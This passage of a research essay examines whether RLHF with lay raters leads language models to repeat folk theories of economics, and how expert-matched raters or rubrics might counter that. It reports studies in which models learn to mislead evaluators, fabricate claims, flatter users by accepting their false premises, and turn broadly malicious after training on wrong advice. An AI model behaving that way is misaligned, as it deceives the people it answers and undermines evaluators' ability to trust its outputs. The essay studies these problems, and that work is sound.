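The closest study concerns personal finance. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), 64 people each played an investor, such as one who wanted steady dividends from established companies. They discussed several shares with an AI adviser and then rated how well each share suited that investor. A financial expert had already scored the shares against the same wishes, so the researchers could measure how closely each person's ratings matched the expert's ranking.

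Some participants compared two versions of the adviser, one extroverted and agreeable, the other reserved and conscientious. They were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, although its advice was worse. This fits premise 4, which requires laypeople to prefer the worse source. However, they liked the adviser's manner and didn't notice the quality of its advice, which could happen in any field. They don't seem to have been applying a folk theory about the economy. Playing a part may also have made them less careful than they would be with their own savings.

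*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) likewise found, in an experiment with 285 American adults, that the style of financial advice influenced how people assessed the message and its safety. Labelling the source as an expert mainly made people think the source knew more. These assessments were strongly linked to how good people thought the advice was.

Research on policy has mostly relied on trained raters. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026), 27 people with backgrounds in fields such as economics, public administration and insurance rated models' explanations of why Chinese workers do or don't join a pension scheme. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), experts ranked social security proposals written by researchers and by models, which were shown in random order. Such studies can show which answers experts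 prefer, but not whether untrained raters would have chosen differently. The three economists who took Lee and colleagues' test answered questions instead of rating answers, so their scores don't show this either.

*PolicyLLM* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for open-ended answers about public policy with those of doctoral students in the subject. The correlation was 0.87, and 94% of the judge's scores were within one point of the students'. This is much closer than the GPT-4 judge came to the dietitians and psychologists. But the judge and the students followed the same rubric, so they might agree less if simply asked which answer was better. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found LLM judges more lenient than 26 industry experts, by 0.46 points on average, when the task was to assess the risk that a merchant poses to a payment company. As with the generous crowd workers,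 this leniency matters for preference data only if it favours some answers over others.

In one social science study, both experts and laypeople judged AI-written survey questions rather than answers. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared two versions of statements about political trust, one written by a model and one that a model had also tested and revised. Experts favoured the first version, while the 238 laypeople had no strong preference.

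Results from health may not carry over to economics, where they could understate or overstate the gap between lay and expert ratings. Laypeople who overlook a vague diagnosis usually have no theory of their own about the disorder, so they naturally have no preference between a vague answer and a precise one. Most households do have a theory about interest rates, and they may prefer an answer that confirms it unless a good explanation of demand changes their minds. Researchers could test this by having households and economists choose between an answer that confirms the households' theory and one that explains demand well.

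## What preference training does with a shared error

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the folk answer about interest rates, that higher rates push prices up, to the economists' answer. Nobody has measured this figure among raters, but it is close to the split among the households surveyed by Andre and colleagues. Premise 4 also requires that training reward the raters' preference, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly it could.

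Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when it scores the folk answer higher by

ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 ratings, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.3. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.80 and 0.89. More ratings make the developer surer of the gap, but the folk answer stays ahead.

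### Why random mistakes do less harm

Now suppose that 70% of raters prefer the right answer, but a fifth of all ratings record the opposite of what the rater meant, for instance because the rater clicked the wrong button. The right answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. It still scores higher in the reward model, but its lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49.

Experiments with reward models show similar resilience. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.757 on a standard test, where guessing would score 0.5, after training on labels of which half were random. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of a public dataset. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The average gap between its scores for the two answers shrank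 much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were swapped (33% for the larger model).

Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, the smaller model's preference flipped in 40% of cases, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the labels on the 30% with the clearest winners flipped its preference in only 23% of cases. Real mistakes are probably spread unevenly too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in the same dataset are noisy, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts usually produce more disagreement.

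A developer who knows how often random flips occur can even undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for methods that train directly on preferences. In the example, it amounts to

(0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.7

which recovers the raters' real preference. But if the developer applies the same correction to the folk answer's 70%, the result is (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 83%. The correction treats the minority who chose the economists' answer as partly made up of slips, so it makes the shared error worse.

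*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared the two kinds of mistake by training simple "student" classifiers to answer science questions from partly wrong labels. In one version, the labels came from a weaker classifier whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly. In the other, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the error rate was the same. Students became substantially more accurate than the randomly flipped labels, but hardly improved on the weaker classifier because they learned its mistakes too. A folk theory is probably closer to the reproducible kind, since a rule like "higher costs mean higher prices" is simple and appears many times in a model's training text.

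### From the score to the model's answers

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why training on these scores includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without it, the ideal model would give only the highest-scoring answer, every time. With it, the ideal model follows a formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

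The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. β is the strength of the penalty. The model stays close to where it started when β is large, and gives the highest-scoring answer almost every time when β is near zero.

Suppose the starting model gives the folk answer 30% of the time and the economists' answer 70% of the time. The table shows how often the ideal model gives the folk answer after training.

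| Penalty | 70% of raters prefer the folk answer | 70% prefer the right answer, a fifth of ratings flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 21% |
| β = 0.5 | 70% | 14% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

For β = 1, the calculation is short. The folk answer's odds start at 30 to 70. Its lead of 0.85 multiplies them by exp(0.85), which is 0.7/0.3, and 30/70 × 70/30 gives even odds. Halving β squares the multiplier. (The match at β = 0.5 between the model's 70% and the raters' 70% is a coincidence of the starting figure.)

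With a weak penalty, the model becomes far more one-sided than the raters were, and even a bare majority can be enough to cause this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to raters whose judgment shifts under stress, a hypothesis they have not yet tested. In their example, a shift from 50% to 53% creates a gap of 0.12 in the scores. If 53% of raters preferred the folk answer and β were 0.1, the model would go from giving it 30% of the time to giving it 59% of the time.

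Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a way of updating beliefs, where the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is new evidence. Under this interpretation, training treats the raters' votes as evidence about which answer is better. Votes that come from a shared misconception don't provide that evidence, but the formula gives them the same weight as other votes.

### What the example assumes

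The table describes an ideal case in which the reward model is fitted to this one pair alone and fits it exactly. A real reward model has to fit many thousands of comparisons at once. The table also assumes that training reaches the best possible result, which practical methods only approximate, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. β means little on its own, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The values in the table are illustrations, not typical settings.

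The most important assumption may be that there are only two possible answers. Suppose instead that the model can explain the economists' view in four ways. Raters prefer the folk answer to three of them by 60% to 40%, but the fourth is so clear that 95% of raters prefer it to the folk answer. The fourth explanation then gets by far the highest score. If the four explanations start with equal shares of the 70%, training at β = 1 cuts the folk answer from 30% to about 8%. Households predicted less inflation after a question about demand, so an explanation that good is possible, though nobody has shown that one exists. Training could just as easily lead the model to an unusually persuasive version of the folk answer.

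*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Light training makes an undesirable kind of answer more common if such answers score higher on average than the alternatives. Stronger training gives more weight to the few highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the direction of the change.

The researchers also tested whether real reward models favour errors. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had public reward models score them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake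 became more common on these questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

This is the closest evidence that reward models favour some errors and that selecting for reward then makes them more common. But the users in these questions stated their mistaken beliefs, so a reward model could favour agreement without favouring any particular belief. A folk theory can be rewarded even when the user states no opinion, provided the rater believes it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and that the problem would then be worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answer. Users who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button do both. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

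### Answers that sound right

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because it sounds confident, even when they hold no folk theory that supports it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The crowd workers missed more errors than the researchers did when they carefully checked a sample themselves, and missed the most in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more confident.

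In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of preference training. Evaluators approved the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more correct. They accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text, and 18 points more often on programming problems. The evaluators had only three to ten minutes for each answer, but many paid raters are also short of time.

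Both studies used models that are now old, but more recent work suggests that the incentive remains. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. Against a "stubborn" listener, the models went from making up about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also made up more claims in conversations about nutrition and house viewings, which they had not been trained on. Rewarding persuasion alone encourages fabrication more than ordinary preference training does, since ordinary raters can mark down the fabrications they catch. The difference is smaller on questions where raters can't catch them.

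An answer's tone carries a little information about whether it is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a rater who knows nothing about the subject has some reason to prefer the answer that sounds sure. But because most wrong answers weren't hedged, a rater judging by hedging alone would do only slightly better than chance.

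The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), warns that such data can give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

A preference for confident answers favours folk theories when the accurate answer needs caveats. "Rent control keeps rents down", for example, sounds more confident than an answer that separates current tenants from future ones. Where the economists' view needs no caveats, a model can state it just as firmly as the folk theory.

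### How the error could spread to questions nobody rated

On questions no rater saw, the reward model has to rely on what the preferred answers had in common. If raters liked the claim that firms pass on their borrowing costs, the reward model might also favour answers in which firms pass on the full cost of a profits tax or a minimum wage. Some of those answers would be partly right, which would make the pattern harder to notice.

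Reward models pick up patterns in raters' preferences and exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features, such as length, that were slightly more common in preferred answers. Preference models relied on these features so heavily that they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of the tests. Reward models could exaggerate a mild preference among raters for everyday reasoning in the same way, but the study examined style rather than beliefs.

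Language models can also apply habits learned in one subject to others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to flatter or to make things up in one field did the same in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. If a model learns from rating errors to tell people what they already think about prices, it may do the same with questions about memory.

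The broadest effects come from experiments with deliberately wrong answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in single fields such as law, education or personal finance. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. Rewarding o3-mini for inaccurate answers also produced this behaviour, so the effect doesn't depend on showing the model wrong answers to copy.

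A folk theory probably wouldn't have such a dramatic effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that the damage depends on whether the model believes what it learns to say. They trained a recent model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% of the time after training on the most absurd mathematics. They also taught it false versions of 12 recent events. Describing a world in which the false version was true did less damage in 11 of the 12 cases than telling the model to assert it, and the model came to believe the falsehood more deeply.

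Folk theories offer plausible explanations, and many people whose writing is in the training text sincerely believe them. If these results carry over to preference training, a model that learns a folk theory of inflation from raters should be sincerely wrong about inflation but otherwise well behaved. That would be less dangerous than malice but harder to detect, because nothing else about the model would look odd. The inference is uncertain because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on written answers, not on preferences.

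### What could hold the error back

A model that already knows the subject well is harder to mislead, but only if the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. If the starting model gives the folk answer 1% of the time, the same 70% vote raises that to 2% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.5, but to 98% at β = 0.1.

Correct answers elsewhere in the data may also help. Most households agree with economists about oil prices, so ratings on that question reward sound reasoning, and the reward model may apply the same reasoning to interest rates. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically that a student model can learn the easy parts of a task from an imperfect teacher and supply the hard parts from its earlier training. A language model might likewise learn from raters to give clear, friendly answers and take its economics from textbooks. This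 is less likely where the ratings consistently contradict the textbooks.

Wang and colleagues found that correct data can stop an error from spreading. Malicious answers appeared only once wrong answers made up about 25% of the training data for health advice, or about 75% for code. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated malicious answers from a model that had learned to write insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. Good answers about medicine may therefore keep a model honest in general without correcting its errors about inflation.

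Other training signals can outweigh the raters if they are strong enough. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from people or from a check of correctness. A developer can therefore add the two rewards together. Suppose a fact-check lowers the folk answer's reward by half a point. Its lead falls from 0.85 to 0.35, and at β = 0.1 the model still gives it 93% of the time. If the fact-check lowers the reward by a full point, the economists' answer has the higher total, and the model gives the folk answer 9% of the time.

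Much the same happens when the pool mixes experts and lay raters. Among the experts surveyed by Andre and colleagues who expected a rate rise to change inflation, about a quarter gave the folk answer, that inflation would go up. If experts choose the folk answer 25% of the time and lay raters 70%, experts must supply about 44% of the ratings for the vote to be even. If they supply 10%, the folk answer still wins 65.5% of the votes, and at β = 0.1 the model gives it more than 99% of the time. Ten economists among a hundred raters would therefore do little good if everyone rated everything, but they could reverse the result if the developer sent them the questions about interest rates.

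## Whether language models give folk theories as answers

Preference training could push a model towards a folk theory, but that doesn't show that any model gives one as an answer. Premise 5 is that models do, and researchers can test it by asking them questions.

A model can give a folk answer because it lacks the correct finding, or because it goes along with a user's false assumption. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a shop owner that higher interest rates lower inflation. The owner then asks it to draft a notice telling customers that the latest rate rise will push up prices across the economy. If the chatbot writes the notice without comment, it passes on a folk theory that it has just contradicted. Better economics in the training text might fix a wrong answer about interest rates, but would do little to stop the chatbot from writing the notice without comment.

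### Direct questions about myths

Early models did badly on questions about popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a 2021 test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly, the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful.

Later models do much better. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether each of 50 popular beliefs about psychology was true. The beliefs included the ideas that memory works like a camera, that hypnosis retrieves lost memories and that it is better to let anger out. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the beliefs, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The paper compares these with two figures from an earlier study of psychology students, 63% and 51%.

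The answer key counts all 50 statements as false, so a model that tended to reject any statement would also score well. A few are arguably true, such as the belief that psychiatric labels stigmatise people.

In another part of the study, the prompt included a short AI-written passage. When the passage argued against the myth, three of the four models accepted none of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 8%. When it argued for the myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. The passages also show that a model can produce both a myth and its refutation, which is unsurprising if the training text contains both.

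People sometimes do better than models. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 28 statements about autism. People were wrong 36.2% of the time, and the models 44.8%. People did best on statements about autistic people's feelings and abilities, such as the myth that they have no empathy. The models did better on myths that scientists have widely debunked, such as the idea that screens cause autism. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism, which may have helped.

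### Myths inside practical requests

Teachers rarely ask a chatbot whether learning styles are real. They are more likely to ask for a lesson plan. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, tested both situations with the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek (V3) and Gemini (2.0). They used 20 myths about the brain and learning, including learning styles, the claim that we use only 10% of our brains and the claim that classical music improves children's reasoning. They presented each myth in four ways:

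1. A direct question about whether the statement is correct.
2. A practical request that takes the myth for granted, such as one for teaching resources for "my visual learners". Serving teachers helped to write these.
3. The same request, with an instruction to base the answer on scientific evidence.
4. The same request, with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions.

Two raters each gave every model each version seven times. For the practical requests, they checked whether the reply hinted at all that the user's assumption was wrong. The table shows how often the models failed.

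| Version | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Practical request | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Request, with evidence instruction | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Request, with correction instruction | 24% | 21% | 14% |

*Myths about the brain*, a university press release (Leonhardt, 2025), reports that the models judged about 80% of the direct statements correctly. That figure includes 16 true statements, which were easier for the models, and they judged only about 74% of the myths correctly. In most earlier studies, teachers accepted 40% to 60% of such myths, so the models did clearly better on direct questions.

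The models lost this advantage when the myth was part of a request. The clearest evidence that missing knowledge wasn't the main reason comes from the true statements, each of which Richter and colleagues turned into a request that assumed the opposite. For example, one true statement was that the two halves of the brain always work together, and the matching request was for ways to encourage creativity through right-brain activities alone. The models judged the true statements correctly about 84% to 94% of the time, but they let the false assumption pass in 58% to 70% of the requests.

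The instruction to correct assumptions worked well, but it may also make models object to things that are true. The study couldn't detect this because every practical request contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to everything would have had a perfect score. A teacher who used the instruction every day would want to know how often it leads to mistaken objections. It is also unclear whether the instruction works by itself. The paper gives an example with only the correction instruction, but *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025) describes it as an addition to the evidence instruction.

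Leaving a myth uncorrected is also less serious than asserting it. A model that suggests diagrams for "visual learners" may still help the class, since most children benefit from a mixture of words and pictures. No teachers answered these requests, so nobody knows whether they would have objected to the myth more often than the models did.

### Going along with the user

Newer models have the same weakness. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%, and Qwen3.5-Plus 99% and 80%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, which explains some of the missing corrections. Users do give such instructions, but the models would probably correct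 more claims without one.

Chen and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, differed on average between correcting a claim and complying with the task. When they added this difference to the model's activity while it wrote, its correction rate rose from 0% to 58%. A single fixed adjustment can hardly contain the facts about many different claims, so the model must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

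Reasoning before answering helps language models only a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote questions about some 13,000 claims at five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the wording was strongest. The researchers also read 240 responses from two of the models, all of which supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the reasoning selected favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence.

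A much smaller cue can change an answer. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess, such as "Is it" followed by a wrong option. Wrong guesses lowered accuracy by up to 15 points, and right guesses raised it by about as much. In 19% of cases, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, switched to an answer the student mentioned, compared with 6% for the full GPT-4.1. A chatbot that follows such cues gives folk answers mostly to people who already hold the folk theory, and a test with neutral questions won't detect this.

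### Economic findings that divide supporters of markets and government

Economics has no close equivalent of the studies of myths. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), is the largest related test. It concerns ideology and uses the published findings in EconCausal, their earlier benchmark. Without seeing the published result, four language models predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect to find. The two sides would expect different results in 1,056 cases, about a tenth of the total. For example, a supporter of free markets expects a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while a supporter of intervention may expect no reduction. Two economics professors checked a sample of these classifications and accepted more than 93%.

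The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of the 1,056 cases, favouring intervention in 507 and markets in 371. Twenty models then predicted the results, and 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The table shows the averages and the main exceptions. Gaps are in percentage points, and some don't exactly match the other columns because of rounding.

| Models | Accuracy when evidence favours intervention | Accuracy when evidence favours markets | Gap |
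|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 |
| Open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |

With this many questions, chance could produce a gap of about six points in either direction for a single model, so the three exceptions are better described as showing no clear leaning than as favouring markets. Not every Claude model is an exception, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of +12.8.

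Lee and colleagues checked whether the pro-market findings were harder to predict. When they matched the two groups of findings by subject and by a difficulty score from another language model, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

A less ideological explanation is that the models were guessing sensibly. About 58% of the 878 results favoured intervention, as did about 60% of the models' predictions that matched either side. If a model can correctly answer half the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 60% of the time, it will be right on 80% of the questions where the evidence favours intervention (50% plus 60% of the other half) and on 70% of the others. This produces a ten-point gap without any political preference. The models' mistakes were also less lopsided than the gaps suggest. Errors that leaned towards intervention outnumbered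 those that leaned towards markets by only about two in every 100 errors for closed models and about seven for open models.

Even a real ideological leaning wouldn't be evidence of folk economics. No laypeople answered these questions, and language models supplied the two sides' expectations. Folk theories also don't always favour government intervention. The belief that rent control works as intended does, but the belief that immigrants steal jobs isn't particular to supporters of either markets or government. The public and economists differ sharply on trade, yet the gap there was only one point, compared with 20 points in healthcare. The test also leaves out questions on which supporters of markets and of government expect the same result, as they may well for interest rates and inflation.

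The study doesn't show that raters caused the gap either. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The gap existed before this training, and it grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points for the larger model and from 9.9 to 20.3 for the smaller. The training may have widened the gap, but it combines several steps, and the comparison can't separate the effect of human ratings from the rest.

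### A model in the role of a British household

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), Bank of England researchers Anesti, Hill and Joseph told GPT-3.5, a very old model, to pretend to be each respondent to the Bank's survey of inflation attitudes. They also gave it data on recent price rises for food, energy and other goods. Its estimates of overall inflation reacted to food and restaurant prices about four times as strongly as those items' share of spending justifies. Real households also give too much attention to grocery prices.

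This resembles a folk theory, but the researchers had asked the model to imitate ordinary people. A model that accurately describes a household's mistake on request may still answer correctly when it isn't imitating anyone. The model also made mistakes that don't look particularly human. It ignored price rises of up to 2% in the "other" category, which makes up most spending, but reacted to larger ones roughly in proportion.

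When the researchers left out the price information, OpenAI's later models gave higher estimates of current inflation, rising by about three percentage points for each year later a model was released. Officially, the training text for some of these models ended on the same date, before prices surged. The researchers suspect that later training on users' preferences introduced news of the surge. If so, feedback can change a model's assumptions about the economy, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training for outsiders to check.

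A direct test would be to ask current models the interest-rate question from the household survey, in neutral words and without assigning them a role. This would be cheap to run, but published examples are hard to find.

### Four possible sources of a folk answer

Suppose that such a test found a model saying that higher interest rates raise inflation. The answer could come from any of four sources, which predict different patterns:

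1. **Text on the web.** The model learned the folk theory from forum posts and opinion columns. It should give the folk answer even before any training on ratings.
2. **Raters.** People preferred the folk answer during training. It should become more common after preference training, and more so with lay raters than with experts.
3. **The user's own cues.** The user's wording assumed the folk theory. The folk answer should become much rarer when the question is neutral.
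4. **Real uncertainty in the research.** Good studies disagree. Experts should be divided too, and the answer may not be a mistake.

These sources can also combine. If raters reward agreement, a model may learn to follow users' cues and then repeat a folk theory from the web that no rater ever saw.

Some experiments have traced other tendencies to a particular stage of training. The developers of OLMo 3 publish copies of their models from each stage, and *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these copies to trace a bias towards harmless options. The chat version had no such bias at first, but it jumped when the developers trained the model on preferences between chat answers. The bias did not jump in the reasoning version, where the preferences concerned the quality of reasoning. Preference training can therefore create a bias, depending on what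 the preferences reward.

Other weaknesses are present before preference training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that OLMo 3 barely distinguished sound statistics from fabricated ones either before or after that training.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design that could be adapted to folk theories. They took two models that had learned from different text and trained each separately on two sets of example instructions and answers, repeating the training with different random seeds to measure chance variation. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that had learned from the same original text had more similar biases than models that shared the later examples. This suggests that the biases come mainly from web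 text, at least for these biases in two fairly old models. But the later training used example answers, not ratings, and a framing bias, unlike a folk theory, isn't a belief about the world.

Two studies looked at preference data and got similar results. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained models on several sets of preferences and found that a hidden bias about jobs depended mostly on the starting model. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant link between an OLMo model's political leanings on US Supreme Court cases and its preference data. This is weak evidence that preference data has no effect, because the data contained relevant documents for only 10 of the 32 cases.

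### A comparison that would separate them

To isolate the effect of raters, a developer could take one model that already follows instructions, collect pairs of its answers about economics, psychology and policy, and have both laypeople and experts rate the same pairs. The developer would then train one copy of the model on the lay ratings and another on the expert ratings, using the same method and number of ratings. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the copies differ by chance.

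All the versions would then answer new questions that have well-established answers. Each question would appear twice, once in neutral words and once from a user who assumes the folk theory. The table gives invented results for the share of answers that repeat the folk theory.

| Version of the model | Neutral question | User assumes the folk theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 10% | 20% |
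| After training on expert ratings | 8% | 25% |
| After training on lay ratings | 25% | 55% |

In this example, the model gave some folk answers before anyone rated it, so those came from its earlier training. On neutral questions, the 17-point difference between 25% and 8% comes from using lay raters instead of experts. The user's cue adds 17 points in the expert-trained copy and 30 in the lay-trained copy, so the lay ratings also made the model more likely to go along with users. If both copies had moved to 25% on neutral questions, the cause would be something about preference training that doesn't depend on who rates.

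The test would need some questions on which laypeople and experts agree, such as how oil prices affect inflation. If the lay-trained copy also did worse on those, its raters may just have been careless. The test would also need a few questions on which experts disagree, where a good answer expresses uncertainty.

No published study seems to have made this comparison. The main obstacle is probably the cost of having economists and psychologists rate thousands of answers. Laboratories that already employ both expert and lay raters could make the comparison with data they hold, if both groups have rated some of the same answers. Outsiders could ask each published copy of OLMo 3 the interest-rate question. That would show whether folk answers become more common at the preference stage, but not whether lay raters caused the increase.

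## Ways to rate answers in fields where intuition misleads

A developer can improve its ratings without first finding out how many folk answers come from raters. Several methods can help, and they address different premises of the argument. Nearly all of them need some expert time, so the results depend heavily on how the developer uses it.

### Sending each question to the right expert

The most obvious remedy is to have economists rate answers about economics and psychologists rate answers about psychology. Lay people would still be confidently wrong, so the first three premises would remain true. But their mistakes would no longer enter the data, which would make premise 4 false.

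Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave an early mathematical account of this idea. They changed the Bradley-Terry formula so that a rater's reliability depends on the question:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (rA − rB)))

Here k is the rater's expertise on that comparison. A rater with a large k nearly always picks the better option, and one with a k of zero picks at random.

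They tested the idea on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, with four simulated raters who were each expert in different situations. Final scores averaged 396 for the pole and 259 for the walker when the program chose raters at random, and 756 and 890 when it always chose the rater with the highest k. The pole scores varied widely between the five runs, so the walker scores are better evidence.

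The k of real raters is unknown. The simulation also left out raters who do worse than guessing, because k never fell below zero. A rater who relies on a mistaken folk theory has, in effect, a negative k. If the right answer is one point better and k is −0.85, only 30% of raters choose it, which is roughly how households split on interest rates and inflation.

According to *REALM* (2026), most developers who train models on example answers from crowd workers take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which answer. *REALM* proposes keeping that record and using it to estimate each worker's expertise. But the method uses no verified answers, so it could presumably give high expertise estimates to workers who share a common folk theory.

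Developers of professional tests are more careful. For *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals and let each write only about topics within their own expertise. It is uncertain whether such close matching helps. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians grading AI answers disagreed no less often when the question fell within their own speciality. This was a weak test, because the researchers had to infer each physician's speciality from the cases that physician had graded.

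Some questions also require expertise in more than one field. Whether a rent cap would make tenants less anxious, for example, is a question for both an economist and a psychologist. Developers can't match ordinary users who give a thumbs-up to questions by expertise, because these users are rating the answers to their own questions. Developers can at most give these users' reactions less weight when the question is about economics.

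### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can improve more ratings by writing a rubric, which other people or models can apply to thousands of answers, than by comparing answers themselves one pair at a time. Here is an invented rubric for the question of how higher interest rates affect inflation.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that higher rates usually lower inflation | +10 |
| Explains that people and firms borrow and spend less | +5 |
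| Mentions that the effect takes many months | +3 |
| Concludes that higher rates raise inflation because firms pass on their costs | −8 |

An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the 18 positive points available. The economists' answer gets 15/18, or 83%, if it leaves out the delay. The folk answer gets −8/18, or −44%, however well it reads. The grader only has to identify what each answer claims, because the expert has already decided which claims are right. The rubric works against premise 1 as well as premise 4, because lay graders don't have to judge the economics themselves, even if they feel able to.

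The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, from OpenAI, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. *PRBench* applies the same design to 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law:

1. A professional writes a realistic question, such as one a client might ask.
2. The same person lists 10 to 30 criteria that a grader can answer with yes or no, and gives each a weight from −10 to +10.
3. A second expert reviews the work and suggests changes.
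4. An automatic check looks for criteria that are vague or that bundle several points together.
5. An independent expert accepts or rejects each criterion. These experts accepted 93.9%.

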